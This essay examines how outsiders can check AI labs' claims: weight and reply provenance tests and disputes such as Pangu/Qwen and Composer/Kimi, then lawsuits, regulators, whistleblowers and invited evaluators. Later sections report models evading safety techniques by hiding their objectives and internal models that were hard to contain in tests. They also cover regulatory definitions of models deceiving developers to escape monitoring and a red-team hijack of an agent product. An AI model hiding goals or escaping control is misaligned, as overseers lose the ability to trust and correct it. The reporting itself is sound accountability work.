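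Knowing a company's capacity does not establish its motives either. Even an exact count of Anthropic's chips would not have been enough to test its denial about Claude Code's lower default effort. An outsider would also have needed to know how many requests customers were sending, how much capacity Anthropic had reserved for training, and what the decision-makers were thinking about.

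## Tests of where a model came from

A company that advertises a model as its own work may have started from someone else's. It could have copied the weights, with or without training them further, or trained new weights on another model's replies (distillation). It may also have no model of its own and run only a wrapper, a service that forwards requests to another company's model under a new name. A test that detects one of these can miss the others.

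| What the company did | What passes from the old model to the new | Test if the weights are public | Test if only replies are available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the weights | Everything | Direct comparison | Tests of which model an endpoint serves |
| Trained a copy further | Much of the arrangement of the weights | Independence test | Provenance test or training-order test |
| Distilled another model | Skills and style, but no weights | None that works reliably | Similar replies, which are weak evidence |
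| Built a wrapper | Nothing, since the old model still answers | There are no weights to inspect | Endpoint tests and technical traces |

### Comparing two sets of weights

Training starts from random numbers, called weights, and traces of those starting values survive it. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small computing units in an arbitrary order. An engineer could shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing the model's replies. Unit 17 in one model should therefore be no more similar to unit 17 in an unrelated model than to any other unit there. If one model began as a copy of the other, units in the same position will usually still be each other's closest match, even after a lot of further training.

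The tester pairs the units of the two models by similarity and checks whether the pairs are in the same order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the position of unit $i$ and the position of its partner, and the layer has $h$ units, the rank correlation is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

The matching score equals 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart and is close to 0 for unrelated models. With only ten units, unrelated models would match perfectly by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. The test then combines the results from all layers into a single p-value.

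A p-value of 1% means that unrelated models would match at least this well 1% of the time. It does not mean there is a 1% chance that the models are unrelated. Testing 141 unrelated pairs at that level should produce one or two false positives. Even a tiny p-value does not show which model was copied from the other, since both may descend from a third.

Zhu and colleagues applied their test to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the software to represent (below about $10^{-307}$). One of the related models, Llemma, had started from copied weights and then trained on 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2's original training used. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. It did not find a relationship between two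 models that the team trained on the same data from different random weights.

Someone who copied a model could defeat this test by shuffling the units afterward. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which pairs the two models' units twice, each time using a different grid of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. A copier would have to shuffle both grids in the same way, so the pairings would still agree. This test lacks the mathematical guarantee behind the first test's p-value, although its results on the 141 unrelated pairs of models looked like ordinary p-values. It can also compare models of different shapes, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

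Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start instead with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. They look for a way to rotate or reorder one model's embeddings to fit another's, then estimate how often unrelated models would fit equally well. Their method made no errors on LeaFBench, a collection of models with known origins. When they added random noise as large as the embeddings themselves to Llama 3.2 3B, the model scored near chance on a knowledge test, but the method still identified its origin. The method also identified the origin of a small Qwen model after they discarded its embeddings and trained new ones with a different tokenizer.

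The p-value in that last experiment was about $10^{-20806}$. A coding error or a mislabeled file is far more likely than that, so the number can't be taken literally. It rules out coincidence if the test's assumptions hold, but it doesn't show whether they do.

None of these tests detects distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher, because the student started from its own random weights.

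### Comparing replies

Many companies never release their models' weights, so a tester has to work from replies. To judge whether a model was fine-tuned from a suspected parent, the tester needs to know whether it differs less from that parent than an unrelated model would. In a test of which model an endpoint serves, the tester looks for any difference from the reference, but here some difference is expected because fine-tuning changes the model.

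Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send short random prompts to both models and record only the next token. For $T$ prompts, the similarity of models $f$ and $g$ is the share on which they agree:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{f(x_j) = g(x_j)\}.$$

The test compares how often a suspect model agrees with its alleged parent and how often it agrees with several control models that are not its parents. If the suspect agrees with the alleged parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. On two collections totaling over 600 models, 90% to 95% of the parent-child pairs the test identified were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true pairs. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, so the figures may not hold for frontier models.

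Between 5% and 10% of accusations were therefore false, which is a lot if a lawsuit depends on the result. The choice of controls also matters, because models trained on similar data can agree for that reason alone. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities than two unrelated models were. *Stemma* (2026), a newer provenance test, needs only text from the suspect model but requires the source model's token scores. It also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to evade the test, though a company hiding a copied model may well try to.

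### The order of the training data

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found evidence that is much harder to explain by similar training data. Labs usually shuffle their training text, and a model memorizes text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. A copy inherits this pattern. An unrelated model should not show it, even if it trained on exactly the same documents, because the pattern depends on the random order the other lab used.

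The tester takes a sample of training passages $x_i$, notes the position $t_i$ at which the original model saw each one, and measures the probability that the suspect model $\mu_\beta$ gives to each passage. Some passages are easier to predict than others, so the tester divides by the probability from an unrelated reference model, $\mu_0$. The test statistic is the rank correlation

$$\phi = \rho\left(\log\frac{\mu_\beta(x_i)}{\mu_0(x_i)},\; t_i\right).$$

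The expected correlation is zero if the suspect model is independent of the original training run, and should be positive, though usually tiny, if the model descends from it. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested models on the models' own training data, the correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance with 1,000 passages, but with a million it is ten standard deviations from zero.

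The team tested 12 models that others had fine-tuned from OLMo and 29 from Pythia, two families whose makers published the order of the training data. They used 5 million tokens of training text for each OLMo descendant and 100,000 for each Pythia descendant. Every OLMo descendant had a p-value below $10^{-4}$, and all but three had one below $10^{-13}$. For Pythia, 25 of the 29 had p-values of at most $10^{-8}$ in at least one pass through the data. In three of the four that went undetected, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

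The method also revealed an apparent error in the public documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training. The model was supposedly trained on a version of the data without duplicates, but the probabilities it assigned to training text correlated with the order of the version that had duplicates (p-value of $10^{-60}$).

Kuditipudi and colleagues also tried to identify a model from its text, without sending it any requests. One method counts the phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data, but it needs a lot of text. With 1.28 million tokens from a Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.025, and after substantial further training even 19.2 million tokens were not enough. A more sensitive method repeats the last part of the original model's training on the same data in a new order, then checks whether the text fits the original better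 than the retrained copies. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014. The retraining takes a lot of compute, and the suspect model in that trial had not been fine-tuned.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs to know the order of the training data. Anthropic could use this test privately to look for copies of Claude, but outsiders would have to trust its records. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a lab could disclose part of the order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so others can repeat the test.

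### Pangu and Qwen

In 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE and said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. On July 4, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei allegedly used upcycling, in which a developer copies parts of a smaller model several times to form a larger one, then continues training.

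The accusation was based on a fingerprint described in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured how widely the weights vary in four kinds of grid at each layer, which gives four curves from the first layer to the last, and calculated how closely the curves of two models rise and fall together. For Pangu and Qwen, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The fingerprint also matched models known to be related, including a Qwen model that Alibaba itself had upcycled.

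Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement reported in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the analysis then disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

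Critics objected that unrelated models can match on this fingerprint too. A correlation of 0.927 measures how closely two curves vary together, not the probability that the models are related. It can be high merely because both curves rise. For example, if the spread of the weights across four layers is 1, 2, 3, 4 in one model and 1, 3, 4, 6 in another, the correlation is 0.99. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) retested the fingerprint in a study of more than 110 pairs of open models and found that the scores of independently trained pairs overlapped with those of pairs from the same series, such as two sizes of Qwen2.5. Even *LLM-Fingerprint*, sweetsky123's re-upload of the accusation, states that some models overlap on two of the four curves.

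The objection weakens HonestAGI's case that the models share copied weights, but doesn't refute it. Chen and colleagues found the fingerprint better at recognizing shared weights than at separating looser relationships, and Zhang and Goldstein report that it was right 99.6% of the time on LeaFBench. But Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their own comparison of 25 models and still list it as of "unclear origin".

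The other evidence is mixed. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's published code contained a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team. This suggests that Huawei reused Qwen's code, which is openly licensed. Huawei said it had marked its open-source components properly, and it could have reused the code without copying the weights. The re-upload also mentions messages from people who claimed to work on Pangu and confirmed the accusation, but its author could not verify their identities. Pangu's different tokenizer does not rule out copying, since a developer can replace a tokenizer and retrain the embeddings, as Zhang and Goldstein did.

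Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can run a stronger test. Huawei could also support its denial with records made during training, if it kept them in a form it could not have altered later.

### Reflection 70B

Outsiders have less evidence of a model's origin when its developer offers it as a hosted service, as the dispute over Reflection 70B showed in September 2024. Matt Shumer, head of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world and described it as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the published weights, and they scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B. Users who compared the weights thought the model looked like the older Llama 3 with an adapter merged in.

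Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to a private endpoint. It performed better than the upload, though not as well as he had announced, and the testers could not see which model was running behind it. Users then reported that a hosted version behaved like Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and left out the word "Claude" when they asked for it. This suggested that the hosted version was passing prompts to Claude and filtering out the name, but a developer who had trained a model on Claude's replies might want the same filter.

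In October, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied serving another company's model but admitted that a bug in the testing code had inflated some of the original scores. The wrapper accusation remained unproved. The failure to reproduce the scores was much better evidence, because anyone with enough hardware could download the weights and repeat the tests.

### Composer and Kimi

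Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, released its Composer 2 model in March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that recorded it. The traffic included a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl", and the letters "rl" suggested that Cursor had applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it again.

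A model name is normally weak evidence, but this one was more convincing because it contradicted the impression Cursor had given, and Cursor had no obvious reason to invent it. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that Yulun Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, then said Composer's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's. A matching tokenizer alone would not have proved that Composer was built on Kimi, since labs also borrow tokenizers, but it was consistent with the model name.

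Cursor's vice president Lee Robinson confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported Robinson's statement that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation for its own training as Moonshot used for the base. Outsiders cannot check this figure without Cursor's training records, but Composer is derived from Kimi even if the figure is right.

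The fact that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 also did not show that Cursor had misused it. Du, Moonshot's head of pretraining, had publicly asked why Cursor was not respecting Kimi's license, but Moonshot later stated that Cursor had permission through a commercial arrangement with the hosting company Fireworks AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Du had identified the model correctly but apparently misjudged whether Cursor was allowed to use it. The next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

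### Accusations of distillation

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's replies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it had linked the accounts to the labs through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. It also said that MiniMax had redirected much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

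Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar charge against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee. OpenAI alleged that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

According to Anthropic's figures, reported in AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot had 3.4 million and DeepSeek had 150,000. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek's would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the text on which it says it pretrained V3. That is far too little to explain V3's general abilities or its low reported training cost. But it could matter in post-training, where a lab can teach a model a new way of reasoning with a fairly small set of good examples.

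Anthropic runs the servers, so its records are good evidence that the accounts sent these requests. Evidence about who controlled the accounts is less direct, because much of the traffic came through resellers, and Anthropic reported that one network of more than 20,000 accounts mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic also cannot tell from its records what happened to the replies. A lab might have used them to train a model, compare Claude with its own products, or write software. Training is the most likely explanation, but that is an inference from the millions of similar requests aimed at particular skills.

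The three labs did not immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of OpenAI's charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. It said it had not deliberately added OpenAI's outputs to V3's pretraining data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This explanation is plausible, and training on those pages would produce some of the same similarities as deliberate distillation.

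It also explains why a model that gives another model's name is weak evidence. In late 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. The web is full of conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a model trained to predict such text may continue in the same way. A lab can also teach its model any name, or put one in the system prompt, so a wrapper around Claude could consistently give its owner's brand. The value of the evidence depends on how much more often a distilled model would give the wrong name:

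$$\frac{P(\text{distilled}\mid\text{name})}{P(\text{not distilled}\mid\text{name})} = \frac{P(\text{name}\mid\text{distilled})}{P(\text{name}\mid\text{not distilled})}\times\frac{P(\text{distilled})}{P(\text{not distilled})}.$$

Suppose 30% of distilled models and 20% of other models sometimes call themselves ChatGPT. Someone who thought a model was 50% likely to be distilled should raise that estimate only to 60% after seeing it call itself ChatGPT.

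Part of the dispute is about rules instead of facts, so a lab could have distilled Claude and still deny that it stole anything. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" when labs apply it to their own models, but complains that the accused labs broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

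Even when the accused lab publishes its weights, outsiders cannot determine whether it trained its model on replies from Anthropic's models, because a student model trained from its own random starting weights will pass an independence test. The most direct check would be to search the lab's training data for the replies in Anthropic's records. An auditor would need both sets of data, and each owner has strong reasons to keep some of its data private.

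## Courts, regulators, insiders and invited evaluators

Courts and some regulators can make a company hand over data it wants to keep private. Employees work inside the lab, and labs let a few outside evaluators test models before release. These groups see things that no customer could discover from an endpoint, but most of what they learn stays confidential.

| Route | Who gets access | To what | Main limits | What reaches the public |
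|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | The other side's lawyers and experts | Training data, logs, code, messages, sworn testimony | Only what bears on the dispute | Rulings, unsealed records, evidence at trial |
| Regulators | Agency staff and experts they appoint | Documents and testimony, and in the EU the model itself | The agency's legal purpose | Lawsuits, fines, anonymized summaries |
| Insiders | Employees | Whatever their work requires | Contracts and the risk of losing a job | Resignations, interviews, leaks |
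| Invited evaluators | Staff of a few institutes | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | The lab's terms, and often only a few weeks | Reports, sometimes after the lab has approved them |

### What lawsuits have revealed

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other the records that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. If a company asks to keep a record confidential, only the opposing lawyers and their experts see it, unless a judge unseals it or describes it in a ruling.

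*Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024, produced the fullest public account of how Anthropic obtained books. According to Judge William Alsup's ruling of June 2025, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies in 2021 and 2022. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Nobody could have learned about the downloads from Claude's replies, which, according to Alsup, passed through software that filtered out copied passages before they reached users.

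Judge Alsup found that training on the books was legal but that Anthropic had acquired the pirated copies wrongfully. The company settled, and a second judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91% of the books. Because the case settled before trial, no Anthropic witness had to explain the downloads in open court.

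Meta's own documents described the training text of its Llama 3 models as coming from publicly available sources, but messages made public in *Kadrey v. Meta* in early 2025 showed staff discussing LibGen, a large collection of pirated books, and one engineer's unease about downloading it on a company laptop. Lawyers for the thirteen authors suing Meta put the downloads from such collections at more than 80 terabytes. Judge Vince Chhabria nevertheless ruled in June 2025 that training on these authors' books was fair use, because they had offered no evidence of harm to their market (PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026)). The authors have asked for permission to appeal, arguing that courts already disagree on the question, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

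One claim is still pending. People who download through BitTorrent usually upload pieces of the same files to others, and the authors suing Meta say it distributed pirated books this way. Meta says any uploading was part of a fair use. To test this defense, rightsholders in three related cases asked OpenAI and Anthropic to disclose how they had downloaded similar collections, but a magistrate judge refused the request (Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*). Discovery against one lab therefore reveals little about its competitors.

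Discovery also depends heavily on the company's search of its own records. In one of the suits against Meta, the company disclosed that it had trained on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, in which a monthly magazine would publish 204. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful to me" (Law360, *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*). On October 19, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen and a similar collection, and to explain how it had acquired nine terabytes of such data that it later deleted (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen*, 2026). A judge can press a company this way for years, which no outside tester can do, but has to rely on the plaintiffs to notice what is missing.

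The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft has required more disclosure about what a lab serves. OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled. In November 2024 its engineers erased some of the experts' results, apparently by accident. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

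A random sample of that size can rule out all but very rare behavior. If a share $p$ of conversations contains a copied article, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

so finding no copies in 20 million conversations would put the rate below about one in 6.7 million. The same logs could help settle arguments about whether ChatGPT got worse in a particular month. But the plaintiffs obtained them for a copyright case, and they can't hand them to researchers who have other questions.

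In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools for finding their articles in its training data and in ChatGPT's replies (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). The accusation comes from OpenAI's opponents in the case, but if it is true, OpenAI could have answered some of their questions about its training data much earlier.

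Unsealed records have also given outsiders rare direct evidence of what executives thought. In one, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers, according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

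### What regulators can demand

A regulator doesn't need to have suffered an injury, so it can act when no customer has grounds to sue. The European Commission has the widest powers on paper. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it require documents and information from the maker of a general-purpose model. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the maker to fix, restrict or withdraw the model.

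These enforcement powers under the Act took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. For models that were on the market before those duties began, companies have until August 2027 to comply. A company that withholds documents or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, 3% of annual revenue would be about $1.4 billion, far above the maximum fine under California's SB 53.

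The Commission can evaluate a model only if it has too little information to judge whether the company is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, such as help with making weapons. A complaint that a chatbot has become lazy would not be grounds for an evaluation. The Commission must protect trade secrets, so the public would probably learn the result of an evaluation only if it led to a formal decision.

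SB 53 requires labs to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by theft or alteration of model weights or by loss of control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Labs normally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

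Few of the failures that companies have described publicly would meet this definition. Anthropic's misrouted requests, OpenAI's flattering update, the edits to Grok's prompt and the false tip to the Philadelphia police did not cause the kind of harm it requires. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary with the details anonymized and combined.

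The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is better placed to investigate ordinary complaints, because its consumer protection powers cover deceptive statements about any product. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in September 2026, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed (Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). On October 14 it sent both companies civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026)). Twelve days later the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

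The request for marketing materials matters most for questions about a lab's conduct. To show deception, the FTC generally has to prove that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. It doesn't have to prove intent. Investigators could therefore compare an assurance such as "We never intentionally degrade our models" with the messages in which engineers decided to lower the default effort. There is no sign that the FTC is pursuing this question, and its known focus is safety incidents.

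A company can challenge a demand, and the FTC needs a court order to enforce one. The agency keeps what it collects confidential during the investigation. The contents of the October demands are public only because an unnamed person described them to Axios. If the agency closes the case without a complaint, outsiders may learn nothing from it.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also had to make disclosures to sell shares. Anthropic (2026) confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, on June 1. The public first saw the document on October 26. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks.

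Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. The State of AI therefore argues that the risk section is a legal representation of what management thinks could go wrong. But a company is much more likely to be sued for omitting a risk than for exaggerating one, so lawyers tend to list everything. A warning that something "could" happen is weak evidence that management expects it. An admission about the past is stronger evidence, such as Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)).

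Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model used in this work could introduce vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems or into the training of later models. The company also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If that ability does decline, an honest statement from Anthropic about how its systems behave could be wrong because a model had misled the people who wrote it.

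The prospectus also describes an "orchestration layer" that assigns work to four kinds of chip, now including AMD's, at several cloud companies. Some of these suppliers compete with Anthropic. Forlini reported Anthropic's warning that they might put their own computing needs first or learn about its business from its use of their machines. Anthropic plans to rely more on data centers that it leases and other companies manage, which will give more companies physical control of the hardware that runs Claude.

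Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and estimated that less than a third of this went to serving customers (Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research took most of the rest. If Anthropic weakened Claude because it was short of computing power, as some suspect, the shortage was partly the result of its choice to prioritize research. But half-year totals can't show whether the servers were overloaded in March.

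Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the company said little about risks to everyone else. This is because a prospectus is meant to help people decide whether to buy the stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found the governance section more interesting. On Mowshowitz's reading, a special class of share lets the founders run the company indefinitely, and the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, the Trust's power to ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports may matter less.

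### What employees can report

Employees can describe systems that no outsider has used. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies have internal models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

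If accurate, this matters more than almost anything a customer could learn by testing an endpoint, but it is nearly impossible to check. The article does not establish how many employees "many" is, which tests they meant, or how the models escaped control. The companies' answers were consistent with the concern but confirmed none of the details.

Other evidence supports part of the account. Anthropic's August risk report covers an unreleased "Model 2", which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers. The released model, Mythos 5, scored 50.3%, so Anthropic did have an internal model that was better at this work. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic might plausibly have kept it internal because it was too specialized to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to competitors.

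Named witnesses are easier to assess than anonymous ones. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in 2026 warned publicly that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*). The resignation is good evidence that the researcher was sincere, but the warning was a judgment about the future, on which well-informed colleagues disagree. An employee who describes a particular event, with a date and a log entry, gives investigators something to look for.

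Contracts once discouraged both kinds of testimony. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Several laws now protect some employees who speak out.

| Law | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
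| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers |
| EU whistleblower directive, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act | Internal channels or authorities, and the public in limited cases |
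| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of companies with listed shares | Suspected securities fraud | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |

SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The third law began to matter for Anthropic's staff when the company listed its shares in November 2026. An employee who thinks a safety statement in the prospectus is materially false can now report it to the SEC with legal protection.

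None of these laws gives general protection to people who talk to reporters, as those in the Axios article did. SB 53 also might not protect an engineer who knows that a product team secretly weakened a model, since a worse chatbot is not a catastrophic risk. To be protected, the engineer would have to find another law that the company had broken, such as a consumer protection law.

### What invited evaluators see

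Labs sometimes let outside specialists test a model before its release. The best known are METR, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two government bodies have worked with labs under voluntary agreements, so their access has depended on the labs' consent.

That access can be much better than a customer's. In September 2025, OpenAI said it had given the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models without their usual restrictions, and the reasoning of the program that monitors for misuse. The institute's testers sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. CAISI's testers combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, to take over a session about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. A customer might eventually have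 found the same flaws, but attackers could have used them in the meantime.

Invited evaluators often have little time, and a short test is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. METR received an early checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 about three weeks before the model's release in April 2025. In that time, METR's staff had to run long programming tasks, read the results and look for cheating. They warned that the model might be capable of more than their tests had shown.

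The right to publish varies too. For METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI showed METR some of the model's full reasoning, which customers do not get, and answered questions about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could at least allow for it. Evaluators who test public weights need no such permission. CAISI, for example, ran the weights of DeepSeek's models itself and published a critical assessment of them in 2025.

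A government can also silence its own evaluators. Mowshowitz reported in one line of *AI #172*, in mid-2026, that the US government had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. This is thin evidence, but if the report is correct, CAISI may still be testing models while the public sees none of the results.

Labs have security reasons for limiting access. Each additional person with access to the weights could steal them or be hacked. Testers who see a training method may later work for a competitor. A version of the model without safeguards can give dangerous instructions to anyone who obtains it. Labs also worry that evaluators will leak the existence of an unannounced model.

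In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues replied that auditors can learn a great deal without taking away a copy of the weights. They could work on the lab's premises and machines, or use a special API that returns a model's internal activity. Anthropic's experience also weakens the objection to letting a few more people use a model. Tens of thousands of people on its feedback platforms could use models with the biological-weapons filters off, so ten vetted auditors would add very little exposure. The objection is strongest against handing over copies of the weights. It does not justify giving evaluators three weeks instead of eight, or having a lab's communications staff approve their conclusions.

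### Levels of assurance

An outside test of a model can range from two people using an API for a week to a team reading internal records for months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. At Level 1, auditors have limited access for a fixed period and take many of the company's statements on trust. At higher levels, they also see internal documents, interview staff and have longer access, so they take less on trust. Level 4 would involve continuous checks strong enough to catch a company actively trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers now, and Level 2 soon for the most advanced.

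The levels are useful because they attach a degree of confidence to a conclusion. A Level 1 audit might find that a lab's review process for prompt changes looks sound, but it could not rule out a second, undocumented way to edit the prompt, such as the one someone apparently used at xAI. To rule that out, an auditor would need access to the production systems and would have to return without warning. Anthropic may move in this direction. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company intends to accept embedded evaluators whether or not other labs do. How much those evaluators can verify will depend on which systems they may inspect and whether they can publish without approval.

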